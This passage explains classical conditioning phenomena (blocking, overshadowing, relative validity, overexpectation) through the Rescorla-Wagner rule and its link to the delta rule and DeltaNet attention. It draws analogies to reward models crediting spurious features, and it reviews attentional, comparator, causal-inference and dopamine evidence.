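Kamin noticed that some of Pavlov's dogs had learned about the stronger cue in earlier experiments, so their apparent overshadowing might have been blocking. To test this, he trained inexperienced rats with a light and a noise together. With an 80-decibel noise, the rats learned about both cues, and after 16 trials the ratios were 0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise. With a 50-decibel noise, the ratios after eight trials were 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. When he then trained rats with the faint noise alone, they learned no faster than rats that had never heard it.

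Overshadowing thus needs no earlier training, but it depends on the relative salience of the cues, meaning how readily an animal notices and learns about each one. A salient noise can also reduce learning about the light. The light almost completely suppressed Theodor's compound-first rats when it had been paired with a noise of 50 or 60 decibels, but the ratio for the light was 0.32 when the noise had been 80 decibels.

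Kamin suggested that overshadowing might be a rapid form of blocking. Rats trained with the light alone were almost completely suppressed by the fifth trial, before rats trained with the faint noise alone showed much fear. Rats trained with both cues together might therefore learn about the light first, which would then block learning about the noise. If so, overshadowing should disappear when rats learn quickly about both cues. Kamin increased the shock to 4 milliamperes, which speeds up learning about even a faint noise, and the rats then feared the light and the 50-decibel noise almost equally. The intensity of the cues had not changed, so a difference in intensity is not enough to produce overshadowing.

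### The same cue with better or worse companions

In blocking, an animal learns about one cue before the second appears. A 1968 experiment by Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price showed that an animal can learn little about a cue when a better predictor is present, even without earlier training on that predictor. *Separate Training Influences Relative Validity* (Mehta, Dumont and colleagues, 2004) describes the experiment's two schedules. A light always came on with one of two tones, and the two groups of rats differed only in how well the tones predicted shock.

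| Trials | Informative tones | Uninformative tones |
|---|---|---|
| Light with tone A | Shock on every trial | Shock on half the trials |
| Light with tone B | No shock | Shock on half the trials |
| All trials with the light | Shock on half the trials | Shock on half the trials |

The rats were less afraid of the light alone if the tones had been informative, a result called the relative validity effect. Neither the number of pairings nor the light's ΔP can explain it, because both were the same in the two groups. A shock followed the light equally often in each group and never occurred without it, so the light's ΔP was 0.5 in both. We cannot calculate the light's conditional contingency, because that would require comparing tone trials with and without the light, and there were no trials with a tone alone.

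The rats nevertheless behaved as if they attributed the shocks mostly to the informative tones. Tone A predicted a shock and tone B predicted its absence, so the light added no information. When both tones were uninformative, the light was at least as good a predictor as either of them, and it was present at every shock.

This is the closest animal case to a reward model learning about a feature that only accompanies the true cause of people's preferences. Suppose all the programs in the earlier example have long comments, including the broken ones. Like the light, the comments accompany success fairly often, but whether the program works is a much better guide to what people prefer. The rats' behaviour suggests that a learner can give such a feature little credit even if it has never seen the true cause on its own. But the rats had seen the light on many trials without a shock. The line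 "all tests passed" never appeared under a broken program, so a learner has no comparable evidence against it.

*Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity* reports the same effect in rats whose fear was measured by how much a cue interrupted their licking. Mehta and colleagues cite similar results in pigeons and in people judging what causes what, so the effect is not limited to fear.

In their own experiment, Mehta and colleagues gave rats food after cue X appeared with cue A, but not after X appeared with cue B. On separate trials without X, some rats learned that A or B signalled food, and others learned that it signalled the absence of food. The rats later searched for food less during X if the cue paired with it had signalled food. For A, the reason resembles blocking, since A already predicted the food that followed A and X together. For B, the rats had learned to expect food that never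 came when X was present, so X could come to signal the absence of food.

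## How does the Rescorla-Wagner rule produce these results?

Kamin proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them, but he had no independent way to calculate how surprising a shock should be. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula. They presented it at McMaster University in May 1969, with Kamin among the participants (Siegel and Allan, 1996, *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*), and published it in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (1972).

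### One error for all the cues

The rule describes how a trial changes the associative strength V of each cue present. Associative strength is the amount by which a cue raises or lowers the predicted outcome, and it starts at 0. On every trial it changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the total strength that the outcome can support. It is larger for a stronger shock and 0 when no outcome occurs. ΣV, the sum of the strengths of all cues present, is the outcome the animal predicts. The difference λ − ΣV is the prediction error. On each trial, the strength of each cue present changes by αβ times this error, where α depends on the cue's salience and β depends on the outcome. The strengths of absent cues do not change.

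The Rescorla-Wagner rule was new in computing the error from the summed strength of all the cues present, so that learning about one cue depends on the others. As Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) explain in *PALMS*, which describes a program for simulating theories of conditioning, the earlier rules of Hull and of Bush and Mosteller gave each cue its own error, λ − V. Learning about a cue therefore depended only on that cue's own strength.

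Suppose αβ is 0.3 for every cue and λ is 1. On the first trial with cue A alone, the error is 1, so A's strength rises to 0.30. On the second trial the error is 0.70, and A gains another 0.21. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error. After eight trials the error is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, and A's strength is 0.94.

We now add cue X to A for eight more trials with the same outcome. The table compares this learner with a control that starts with the compound trials.

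| Compound trial | Error before the trial, A already trained | X after the trial, A already trained | Error before the trial, control | X after the trial, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.400 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.160 | 0.468 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.500 |

X's strength ends near 0.03 if A already predicts the outcome and at 0.50 if it does not. If each cue's error were computed from that cue's strength alone, X would reach 0.94 in both cases, and no choice of learning rates would produce blocking.

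The size of the effect follows from the starting errors. During the compound trials, both learners remove 60% of the error each time, since each of the two cues contributes 30%. They differ only in the error they begin with, which is 1 for the control and (1 − αβ)ⁿ for a learner that has had n trials with A. X therefore gains that same fraction of what it gains in the control. If we define the blocking index as 1 minus the ratio of X's strength to its strength in the control, we get

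blocking index = 1 − (1 − αβ)ⁿ

Qiao (2025) proves this result in *Attention as Conditioning*, a study of neural networks discussed at the end of this section. Qiao also simulated the rule at five learning rates between 0.1 and 0.5, with eight trials in each phase. The simulated index matched the formula to within one part in ten million. At a learning rate of 0.3, the index was 0.942. This match confirms the algebra but is not evidence that animals follow the rule.

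The formula does fit several of Kamin's results. It does not include the number of compound trials, and tripling that number made no difference to his rats' results. With only four trials of A, the index falls to 0.76 and X's strength reaches 0.12, which fits the modest learning he found after four noise trials. A stronger shock raises λ. If λ rises to 2 when X appears, the first error is 1.06 instead of 0.06, and X's strength ends at about 0.53. Extinguishing A before the compound trials restores the full error, but extinguishing it afterwards does not strengthen X, because the rule does not change the strength of an absent cue.

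The rule also explains why the order of training mattered. If the compound trials come first, X reaches 0.50 and keeps that strength when A is then trained alone. If A is trained first, X gains only 0.017 on the first compound trial, instead of the 0.300 it would gain without that training, so Azorlosa and Cicala regarded their one-trial result as strong support for the rule.

These comparisons concern only which cues should be stronger. The rule does not specify how associative strength translates into bar presses, so a strength of 0.50 does not correspond to any particular suppression ratio.

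### The chamber as a cue

Rescorla and Wagner explained Rescorla's experiments with random shocks by treating the chamber as a second cue alongside the tone. The chamber's sights and smells are present both during the tone and in silence. Psychologists call this background the context, and the rule treats it like any other cue. A shock in silence strengthens the context alone. When a shock later comes during the tone, the context already predicts part of it.

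Suppose a session is divided into equal intervals and a shock occurs in 40% of them, whether or not the tone is on. The value of λ is 1 when a shock occurs and 0 when it doesn't. In silence, the context's strength stops changing on average when it equals the probability of shock, 0.4. If it were lower, the increases after shocks would outweigh the decreases after intervals without them. During the tone, the combined strength of the context and the tone must also equal 0.4. The context's strength is already 0.4, so the tone's is 0.

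If the probability in silence is only 0.1, the context's strength settles at 0.1 and the tone gains the other 0.3. In general, the context's strength settles at P(outcome given no cue), and the combined strength of the cue and context settles at P(outcome given cue). The cue's own strength is therefore the difference between the two probabilities, ΔP.

| Schedule | Context | Tone | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
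| Shock probability 0.4 with tone, 0.4 without | 0.4 | 0 | – |
| Shock probability 0.4 with tone, 0.1 without | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Shock probability 0.4 with tone, 0 without | 0 | 0.4 | – |
| Shock probability 0.5 with tone, 0.75 without | 0.75 | −0.25 | – |
| Shock probability 0.5 with tone, 0.5 without; a light signals every shock in silence | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An animal that follows the rule therefore behaves as if it had calculated two probabilities and subtracted one from the other, though it only adjusts its expectations after each interval. Siegel and Allan make this point. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Robert Rescorla* (2024), Rescorla never argued that an animal directly grasps the contingency.

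The rule explains some results that other theories could not easily explain. With no shocks in silence, it gives the tone a final strength of 0.4 or 0.1 when the shock probability is 0.4 or 0.1, whereas a theory based on comparing expected waits predicts equal fear in both cases. It also explains why extra outcomes weaken a cue less when another cue signals them. In the last row of the table, the light becomes associated with the shocks in silence, the context loses its strength, and the tone's strength rises from 0 to 0.5, which equals its conditional contingency.

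A negative strength explains both tests for conditioned inhibition. It subtracts from the strength of a cue the rat fears when the two cues are presented together, and it must return to 0 before the inhibitory cue can become frightening. The rule also gives cue B a negative strength when an outcome follows cue A alone but not A and B together. In *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, Rescorla (2003) shows that A's strength then approaches λ and B's approaches −λ.

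All the strengths in the table are averages. The actual values fluctuate around them, and a learner needs time to reach them. Under random training, the tone gains a little strength at first, because early shocks during the tone strengthen it before the context reaches its final value, but this strength then fades. Some of the fear that Kremer found after random training might therefore reflect incomplete learning, especially if the noise was much more salient than the chamber.

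The evidence that animals learn about the context in this way is mixed. If they do, shocks without any signal should make the chamber block later learning, but Azorlosa and Cicala's rats still learned to fear the light after 20 such shocks. The researchers concluded that their procedure had probably not conditioned the rats to the chamber. Low salience of the context could explain this. If αβ for the context were 0.02, 20 shocks would raise its strength to only 0.33, and it would fall again between shocks.

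### When outcomes and their absence have different effects

The tone's strength equals ΔP only if β is the same whether or not the outcome occurs. If learning is twice as fast when a shock occurs as when it does not, the context's strength no longer settles at the probability of shock. A probability of 0.4 gives a strength of 0.57, and a probability of 0.1 gives 0.18. The tone's strength is the difference, 0.39, instead of 0.3. It is still 0 when the two probabilities are equal, so the rule still predicts no lasting fear after random training.

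One good reason to allow unequal learning rates is that, with equal rates and equally salient cues, the rule does not predict the relative validity effect, in which rats feared a light less if the accompanying tones were informative. If we leave out the context, the light's strength settles at 1/3 in both groups. With informative tones, tone A settles at 2/3 and tone B at −1/3, so the light and tone together total 1 with A and 0 with B, which matches the outcomes. With uninformative tones, each tone settles at 1/6, and both totals are 1/2.

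If learning is twice as fast on trials with a shock as on trials without one, the light's associative strength stays at 1/3 with informative tones but reaches 4/9 with uninformative ones. The rats' behaviour differed in the same direction. Fixman and colleagues' simulator lets users enter two values of β to account for such results. The rule can therefore explain relative validity or reproduce ΔP exactly, but not both with the same values of β.

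### Sharing a fixed total

When two new cues appear together from the start, their strengths grow until their sum reaches λ. On every trial they face the same error, so each cue's gain is proportional to its salience. The final strength of A is

V_A = λ · α_A / (α_A + α_B)

Suppose αβ is 0.3 for a bright light and 0.1 for a faint noise. Trained alone, each would eventually reach an associative strength of 1. Trained together, the light reaches 0.75 and the noise 0.25. This is overshadowing, and it fits Kamin's suggestion that the more salient cue blocks the other as both are learned.

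Kamin also found that a stronger shock removed the difference between a light and a faint noise. In the rule, a stronger shock means a larger λ, which raises the strengths of both cues but keeps their ratio at 3 to 1. Since a rat's pressing cannot fall below zero, both cues might suppress it almost completely even though one is three times as strong.

The fixed total also implies that pairing a cue with food can weaken the animal's response to it, an effect called overexpectation. If two cues are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the same outcome, the animal should predict twice the outcome it gets. The error is 1 − 2 = −1, and with an αβ of 0.3 each cue falls to 0.70 after one trial and eventually to 0.50. A rule based on the number of pairings predicts that the response will grow, while a rule that gives each cue its own error predicts no change.

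Rescorla describes a test of this prediction by Lattal and Nakajima (1998). Their rats first learned that a light and two sounds, A and B, each signalled a food pellet. The rats put their heads into the food tray about equally often during A and B. Next, the light and B came on together, followed by a single pellet, while A was absent. When the researchers tested both sounds again, the rats still responded strongly to A but much less to B. Loss of interest in the pellets or forgetting should have reduced responding to both sounds.

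The opposite effect, called superconditioning, occurs when an animal expects less than it gets. Rescorla trained pigeons to expect immediate grain after either of two visual cues, A and B, but no grain when a noise accompanied them. He then gave delayed grain, a weaker outcome, after B alone and after A with the noise. The pigeons came to peck less at B but pecked more at A in the final test, even though A had also led to a poorer outcome than before.

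The rule accounts for both changes. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 1, the noise has a strength of −1, and delayed grain supports a strength of 0.6. The error for B is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The strengths of A and the noise sum to 0, so the error when they occur together is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Delayed grain therefore strengthens A and weakens B.

Rescorla calls the rule "primitive, but still serviceable" and reports later evidence that cues presented together do not always change by the same amount. Even so, these two predictions support the rule more strongly than blocking does, because Rescorla and Wagner knew about blocking when they devised it.

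### Gradient descent on squared error

The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already published effectively the same formula in 1960 as a way to train adaptive circuits. It is now known as the Widrow-Hoff rule or delta rule. Rescorla and Wagner arrived at theirs almost independently, according to Milin, Tucker and Divjak (2020) in *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions*. The two rules are effectively identical because Rescorla and Wagner chose to compare the outcome with the total strength of all the cues. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the equivalence in 1981.

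We can derive the rule from the aim of predicting well. Measure the mistake on a trial by half the squared error:

L = ½(λ − ΣV)²

Slightly increasing the strength of a cue that is present changes the loss L at the rate −(λ − ΣV). If the cue is absent, L does not change. Gradient descent reduces a loss by moving each adjustable number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A step of size αβ changes the strength of each cue present by αβ(λ − ΣV), which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The step size differs for cues with different salience.

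The Rescorla-Wagner rule's equivalence to the delta rule, which is used to train simple networks, brought it into research on human learning. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people learned to diagnose a common and a rare disease from patients' symptoms. The two diseases were equally likely when one particular symptom was present, but people diagnosed the rare one more often. A simple network trained with the delta rule did the same. In such a network, a symptom's strength depends on the competing symptoms as well as on how often each disease accompanies it.

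The Rescorla-Wagner rule and the perceptron, a simple neural network, have equivalent formulas, but Dawson finds in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* that they can predict different results for some experiments because their algorithms differ in detail.

### Which cues end up with the credit?

The rule reduces squared error, so the associative strengths settle at the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the outcome on the cues, provided that training mixes all kinds of trial for long enough and the learning rates are equal for outcomes and their absence. Each coefficient measures how the outcome changes with one cue while the others stay fixed. When the cues' effects add up, the coefficient equals the cue's conditional contingency. *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Danks, 2003) covers the subject more generally.

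Suppose a learner that follows the rule has to predict whether people will approve of each of 100 programs. Half of the programs work, and people approve of exactly those. Long comments appear in 40 of the 50 working programs and 15 of the 50 broken ones. People therefore approve of 73% of the programs with long comments and 22% of the others, so ΔP for long comments is about 0.51. At first, long comments gain some associative strength. The learner then predicts too much approval for broken programs with long comments and too little for working programs with short ones. Correcting these errors eventually reduces the strength of long comments to 0 and raises the strength of the program working to 1.

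This protection depends on trials in which one feature appears without the other, and on when those trials occur. Kamin's compound-first rats received trials with light and noise together, then trials with noise alone. Under the rule, the light could not lose strength during the later trials because it was absent from them, but it would have lost its strength if Kamin had mixed the two kinds of trial for long enough.

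Perfectly redundant features always occur together, like working programs and the line "all tests passed" in the earlier example. The learner therefore predicts perfectly whenever the strengths of the two features add up to 1, whether they are 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1. Once the rule reaches any of these combinations, the error is zero, so further training doesn't change the strengths.

The line's final associative strength depends on its salience and on what the learner already knows. If both features start at 0 and are equally salient, each ends at 0.5. If the line is three times as salient as whether the program works, it ends at 0.75. The learner would then predict 0.75 for a broken program with the line added, although people would never approve of that program. Blocking protects the learner only if it has already learned to recognise working programs. If it learned about the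 line first, blocking will prevent it from learning much about whether programs work.

### Error correction in neural networks

Qiao used blocking to compare different designs of attention, the part of a language model that retrieves information from earlier in its input. In a family of designs called linear attention, the model builds a table of associations as it reads. Each new item supplies a key, which corresponds to a cue, and a value, which corresponds to an outcome. The simplest design adds every new association to the table, whatever the table already contains. Another design, DeltaNet, uses the table to predict the value from the key, then adds only a fraction of the difference between the actual and predicted values. Its formula is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the outcome represented by a list of numbers instead of a single number.

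The algebra therefore implies that DeltaNet's update must show blocking and that the simple additive update must show none. But a trained model learns its own representations of cues, so this difference might not have survived training. Qiao trained small models on random sets of cue-outcome pairs, then tested them on a blocking experiment that was not part of their training. In single-layer models, the blocking index was 0.084 with error correction and 0.002 without it. Both kinds of model had learned the original task about equally well, so the difference does not simply reflect poor learning by one of them.

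An index of 0.084 is far below the theoretical 0.942. This may be partly because the measure compared the direction of the model's output with that of the expected outcome and ignored its size. Qiao therefore ran a second test that combined the blocked cue with another cue trained to predict a different outcome. This test gave 0.103 with error correction and 0.017 for the additive design. The ordering was the same, but the size of the effect depends on how it is measured.

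The effect also depends on how the network represents two cues together. In the formula for the blocking index, a compound is the exact sum of its cues. When Qiao rescaled the compound to the same overall size as a single cue, the index for the untrained update rule fell from 0.942 to 0.672. Rescaling weakens the contribution of the familiar cue, so the compound no longer fully predicts the outcome, and the remaining prediction error drives learning about the new cue.

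*Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) reports blocking, overshadowing and overexpectation in a different kind of network, with units modelled on cortical neurons. Each unit adjusts its connections to reduce the difference between its activity and the activity that the cues predict. But the network also learns faster when an outcome is surprising, so its behaviour does not depend on error correction alone.

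Softmax attention, the standard design in language models, showed no blocking in Qiao's tests, but reward models built from such language models may still have cue competition. Qiao tested associations that a model forms while it reads a single input, when its weights are fixed. Training a reward model changes the weights by gradient descent over many comparisons, and that process can correct errors whichever kind of attention the model uses.

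## Is prediction error the reason for blocking?

The Rescorla-Wagner rule reproduces blocking, but this does not prove that animals learn by correcting prediction errors. Kamin's rats could have ended up unafraid of the light for other reasons.

Nicholas Mackintosh (1975) proposed that animals learn to ignore a cue that predicts an outcome less well than its companions do. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall (1980) proposed that animals stop attending to a cue when nothing surprising follows it. Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel's comparator account (1988) holds that the rats did associate the light with shock but did not show it, because the noise had a stronger association. Others hold that animals, or at least people, reason about causes and conclude that the noise is enough to explain the shock.

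Two tests help to separate these accounts:

| Account | Does blocking occur after a single compound trial? | Does extinguishing fear of the noise afterwards restore fear of the light? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Yes | No |
| Learned inattention | No | No |
| Attention after surprise | No | No |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes |
| Causal inference | Yes | Yes |

Two earlier results match the first row. Azorlosa and Cicala found blocking after one compound trial, and Kamin's rats still did not fear the light after he extinguished their fear of the noise. But other experiments have had different results on both questions.

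### Learning to ignore the light

Mackintosh's original theory specified only whether attention to a cue should rise or fall. Mike Le Pelley later supplied equations, which Fixman and colleagues include in their simulator. When an outcome occurs, attention to a cue changes roughly as follows:

change in attention = θ × (error of the other cues − error of this cue)

Here θ sets how fast attention changes. Suppose the noise has an associative strength of 0.94, the light has none, and the shock supports a strength of 1. The noise alone would leave an error of 0.06 and the light alone an error of 1. If θ is 0.3, attention to the light falls by about 0.28 after the first compound trial. Because attention sets the learning rate, the rat then learns about the light more slowly.

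Pearce and Hall made attention depend on how surprising recent outcomes have been. In a later version of their theory, a cue's attention α after each trial is

α_new = γ|λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ)α_old

where γ is the weight given to the latest trial. The prediction error determines how much attention the cue receives next time. It does not determine how much the animal learns on the current trial, which is proportional to αλ.

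Suppose γ is 1, the noise fully predicts the shock, and a cue with full attention gains 0.3 from each shock. The light is unfamiliar, so it has full attention on the first compound trial and gains 0.3. Because the shock was no surprise, attention to the light then drops to 0, and the light gains nothing on the second trial. This fits Kamin's finding that rats learned about the light only on the first compound trial, but not Azorlosa and Cicala's evidence of blocking on that trial.

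Mackintosh's attentional theory implies that an animal will quickly learn new things about a cue that has become a reliable predictor, while Pearce and Hall's implies that it will learn them slowly. Fixman and colleagues report experimental support for both theories. Le Pelley combined them by multiplying the two kinds of attention. He also added the summed prediction error to Mackintosh's theory, which had difficulty explaining conditioned inhibition without it. In these newer theories, changes in attention supplement error correction rather than replace it.

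An animal that has learned to ignore a light should be slow to learn when the light later becomes the only signal. *Blocking in Rabbit Eyeblink Conditioning Is Not Due to Learned Inattention* (Allen, Padilla and Gluck, 2002) tested this in 18 rabbits. A puff of air to the eye makes a rabbit blink, and after enough pairings the rabbit also blinks at a cue that precedes the puff. One group received 700 trials in which a tone preceded the puff, while a control group spent the same number of sessions in the chamber without tones or puffs. Both groups then received 500 trials with the tone and a light together. When the light appeared alone, the tone-trained group blinked less than the control group, so blocking had occurred.

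The researchers then paired the light alone with the puff for 500 trials, and did the same with a third group that had never seen the light. The blocked rabbits did not learn more slowly than these naive rabbits, which counts against learned inattention. The blocked rabbits blinked more often overall, and the gap between the groups did not change reliably as training went on.

The evidence is not strong, however. Each group had only six rabbits, and the researchers excluded one blocked rabbit because it never learned to blink at the light. They suspected a sensory problem, but extreme learned inattention would produce the same failure. The blocked rabbits had probably learned a little about the light during the compound trials, and this head start could have hidden some inattention.

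The result is also a weaker test of Pearce and Hall's theory than of Mackintosh's. When the light first appears without the tone, the puff is surprising again, so attention to the light should soon recover. The researchers analysed the results in blocks of 50 trials, which could hide a brief delay.

In other experiments, animals and people did lose attention to a blocked cue. Allen and colleagues describe a study by Kruschke and Blair (2000) in which people learned to diagnose diseases from symptoms. Earlier training with one symptom blocked learning about another, and people later had difficulty learning about the blocked symptom in a new task. Baxter, Gallagher and Holland (1999) studied rats that had lost one input to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. When working for food, these rats showed normal blocking but were not slow to learn about the blocked cue afterwards.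 Blocking can therefore occur without a loss of attention, even if the two often occur together.

### Learned but not expressed

According to the comparator account, as *Selectivity in associative learning* explains it, blocking happens when the animal responds at test, not during training. When the light comes on alone, it reminds the rat of shock directly and also of the noise that used to accompany it, which is itself associated with shock. The rat compares the two associations with shock and responds to the light only to the extent that the light's is stronger. After 16 trials of noise and shock without the light, the noise's association is stronger, so the rat responds little to the light.

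If this is right, extinguishing fear of the noise should reveal fear of the light, without another pairing of light and shock. In 1985, Matzel, Schachtman and Miller reported such a recovery after overshadowing, and in 1999, Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller reported it after blocking. These results are hard to explain if the animals had failed to learn about the weaker cue, because the extinction trials could not have taught them that it went with the outcome.

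Recovery is not reliable, though. Kamin did not find it, and neither did *The fate of redundant cues*. In the latter study, animals first received food after cues A and X together and after cues B and Y together. The experimenters then presented A without food and Y with food. Comparator theory predicts that responding to X will increase and responding to B will decrease, but neither changed significantly. The 56 presentations of A without food may have been too few, since Blaisdell and colleagues' work suggests that recovery requires many extinction trials. But as *The fate of redundant cues* points out, the theory does not explain why so many should be necessary.

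Even a reliable recovery would not prove that the association existed before the noise was extinguished. Van Hamme and Wasserman (1994) changed the Rescorla-Wagner rule so that a cue that is absent, but that the animal has reason to expect, also changes in strength, in the opposite direction from the cues that are present. If the noise has a strength of 0.94 and comes on alone without a shock, the error is −0.94. If the learning rate for the absent light is −0.1, the light gains 0.094. Under this version of the rule, the rat learns about the light during extinction of the noise, rather than revealing what it already knew.

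### Working out the cause

People can also change their minds about a cue when it is absent. In backward blocking, they first see cues A and X together before an outcome, and later learn that A produces the outcome by itself. David Shanks (1985) found that this later information lowered people's ratings of X as a cause. The original Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain the change, because it updates only the cues that are present, and X was absent when people learned about A alone.

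The change makes sense as an inference. Suppose a patient has an allergic reaction after eating shrimp and peanuts together, and each food independently had a 50% chance of always causing a reaction in this patient. The reaction rules out both foods being harmless, which leaves three equally likely possibilities: only shrimp causes reactions, only peanuts do, or both do. The probability that peanuts cause a reaction is now 2/3. If the patient then reacts to shrimp eaten alone, only the first and third possibilities remain, and the probability falls back to 1/2.

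This is only partial blocking, because the patient still has no idea whether peanuts are safe. The patient can draw a much firmer conclusion if reactions add up, so that two harmful foods cause a worse reaction than one. In that case, if the combined meal caused no worse a reaction than shrimp alone, peanuts added nothing, and the probability that they cause a reaction falls to 0.

| What the patient knows | Probability that peanuts cause a reaction, if reactions do not add up | Probability if reactions add up |
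|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reaction to both foods together | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Same reaction to shrimp alone | 1/2 | 0 |

In a study of judgments about food allergies, Lovibond and colleagues (2003) found that both ordinary and backward blocking were stronger when people had reason to believe that the effects of two foods add up. This is hard to explain if each trial only adjusts the strengths of cues, because the belief is about how to interpret the trials, not which cues and outcomes occurred in them. The Rescorla-Wagner rule adds the strengths of cues whatever the learner believes.

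These results show that reasoning can produce blocking in people judging causes, but not that rats reason in the same way. Kamin's compound-first rats provide a rough test of backward blocking, but the delay before their test could explain why they feared the light less than the compound-only rats did. Backward blocking in people also doesn't rule out every form of error correction, because Van Hamme and Wasserman's version of the rule can produce it too. In their version, when A alone produces the outcome, the error is positive and the absent X loses strength.

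### Dopamine and unexpected rewards

Another way to test the error account is to look for the prediction error in the brain. Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and motivation through its action on many other brain areas. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), early recordings in monkeys found that 55% to 80% of these neurons behaved as a prediction error signal should. They fired more when a reward was unexpected, did not change their firing when it was fully expected, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

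In ordinary conditioning, pairings and prediction errors change together, so a neuron might follow either, but blocking separates the two. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, trained two monkeys with four stimuli, usually pictures on a screen. Fruit juice followed picture A but not picture B. The researchers then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y were paired with juice equally often, but the juice was surprising only after B and Y. Finally, the monkeys saw X and Y each on its own.

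| Measurement | X, added to the trained picture | Y, added to the untrained picture |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent licking for juice in the final test | 0 ms | 323 ms |
| Neurons that responded to the picture alone, out of 85 | 16 | 55 |
| Neurons that responded to juice early in compound training, out of 38 | 9 | 19 |
| Neurons that fired less when no juice followed the picture alone, out of 85 | 1 | 30 |

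The monkeys learned little about X, and their neurons acquired little response to it. Most of the neurons that did respond to X had also responded to B before any juice followed it, so they may have responded to X only because it resembled a rewarded picture. The monkeys looked at X for about as long as at the other pictures, so they saw it. But an animal can look at something without readily learning about it, so this does not rule out learned inattention.

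The direction of the neurons' response is more informative. When juice unexpectedly followed B, 11 of 13 neurons fired more. When expected juice failed to follow A, 8 of 10 fired less. The Rescorla-Wagner error, λ − ΣV, is likewise positive in the first case and negative in the second. In Pearce and Hall's theory, attention depends on the size of the error regardless of its sign, so both surprises should have the same effect. Waelti and colleagues therefore concluded that the neurons fit an error-correction theory better than an attentional one.

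These recordings show that a signal with the right properties exists, but the neurons might reflect learning that happens elsewhere. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues therefore created the signal artificially in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013). They genetically altered dopamine neurons in rats so that pulses of light through an optical fibre would make the neurons fire. The rats first learned that a sound signalled sugar water at a port in the chamber wall. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound. Normally, the rats should have learned little about the lamp, because the sound already predicted the sugar water.

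In one group, the researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons for a second each time the sugar water arrived. A second group received the same stimulation between trials. A third group received the light pulses with the sugar water, but lacked the genetic change that makes the neurons respond to them. The next day, the lamp flashed alone. The first time it did, rats in the first group spent more time at the port than rats in the other two groups. The stimulation had restored learning about the lamp, but only when it coincided with the reward.

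The stimulation did not seem to work by making the sugar water more attractive. When Steinberg and colleagues paired stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours, rats did not come to prefer that flavour. In other experiments, stimulation at the time of an expected reward kept rats responding to a cue after the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water or nothing. Some of this effect remained the next day, without further stimulation.

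The groups differed reliably on the first test presentation, but the difference averaged over all three just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). In a preliminary experiment without stimulation, blocking was reliable over three presentations but not on the first. Restored learning was therefore clearest on the presentation where blocking had not been reliable in the preliminary experiment.

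Chang, Gardner and colleagues tested whether dopamine is necessary for learning from surprise. When they suppressed brief bursts of dopamine activity in rats, the rats no longer learned about unexpected rewards, whether the surprise was an additional reward or a change to a different flavour of the same value. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, two equally valuable flavours support the same λ, so exchanging one for the other should cause no prediction error. Dopamine must therefore respond to more than the amount of reward.

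*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reached a related conclusion from three experiments. The experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The rats associated the cues with the particular events that followed, including unrewarding ones, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Dopamine may therefore signal that something unexpected has happened, as well as that an outcome was better than expected. This is a broader kind of prediction error than the single number in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it could still cause blocking, because an expected outcome is not surprising in either way.

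Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, point out that blocking alone is weak evidence for the error account, because rival theories also predict blocking. They and their colleagues therefore tested crickets for an effect they call auto-blocking, in which a cue blocks later learning about itself. In the original experiments, crickets smelled an odour before receiving water while a drug interfered with octopamine, a chemical that seems to carry the reward error in insects. The crickets did not learn to respond to the odour, either then or when the researchers repeated the training without the drug.

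The researchers think the drug stopped the crickets from learning the response but not from learning to expect water, so the water caused no prediction error in the second round of training. Terao and Mizunami found the same effect when an odour preceded salt water, which crickets dislike, though this learning involved dopamine instead of octopamine. The explanation assumes that crickets store the expectation separately from the response. Otherwise, they should have learned normally once the drug had worn off.

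### Feedback in the cerebellum

Dopamine does not account for all blocking. When a rabbit learns to blink before a puff of air, the learning happens mainly in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where a different circuit seems to calculate the error. The air puff activates the inferior olive, a group of cells in the brainstem, which sends a signal to the cerebellum. As the rabbit learns to blink at a tone, the cerebellum increasingly inhibits the olive, and the puff produces a weaker signal. This inhibition corresponds to the subtraction in λ − ΣV.

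Kim, Krupa and Thompson (1998) used a drug to interfere with this inhibition in rabbits that had already learned about one cue. The rabbits then learned about a second, redundant cue, so blocking had disappeared. This shows that blocking in this task depends on this inhibitory feedback. It doesn't completely rule out a role for attention, because without the inhibition the brain receives an unexpectedly strong signal from the puff, and on Pearce and Hall's theory such a surprise would maintain attention to the new cue. But Allen and colleagues found that blocked rabbits were not slow to learn about the light, which makes that explanation less likely.

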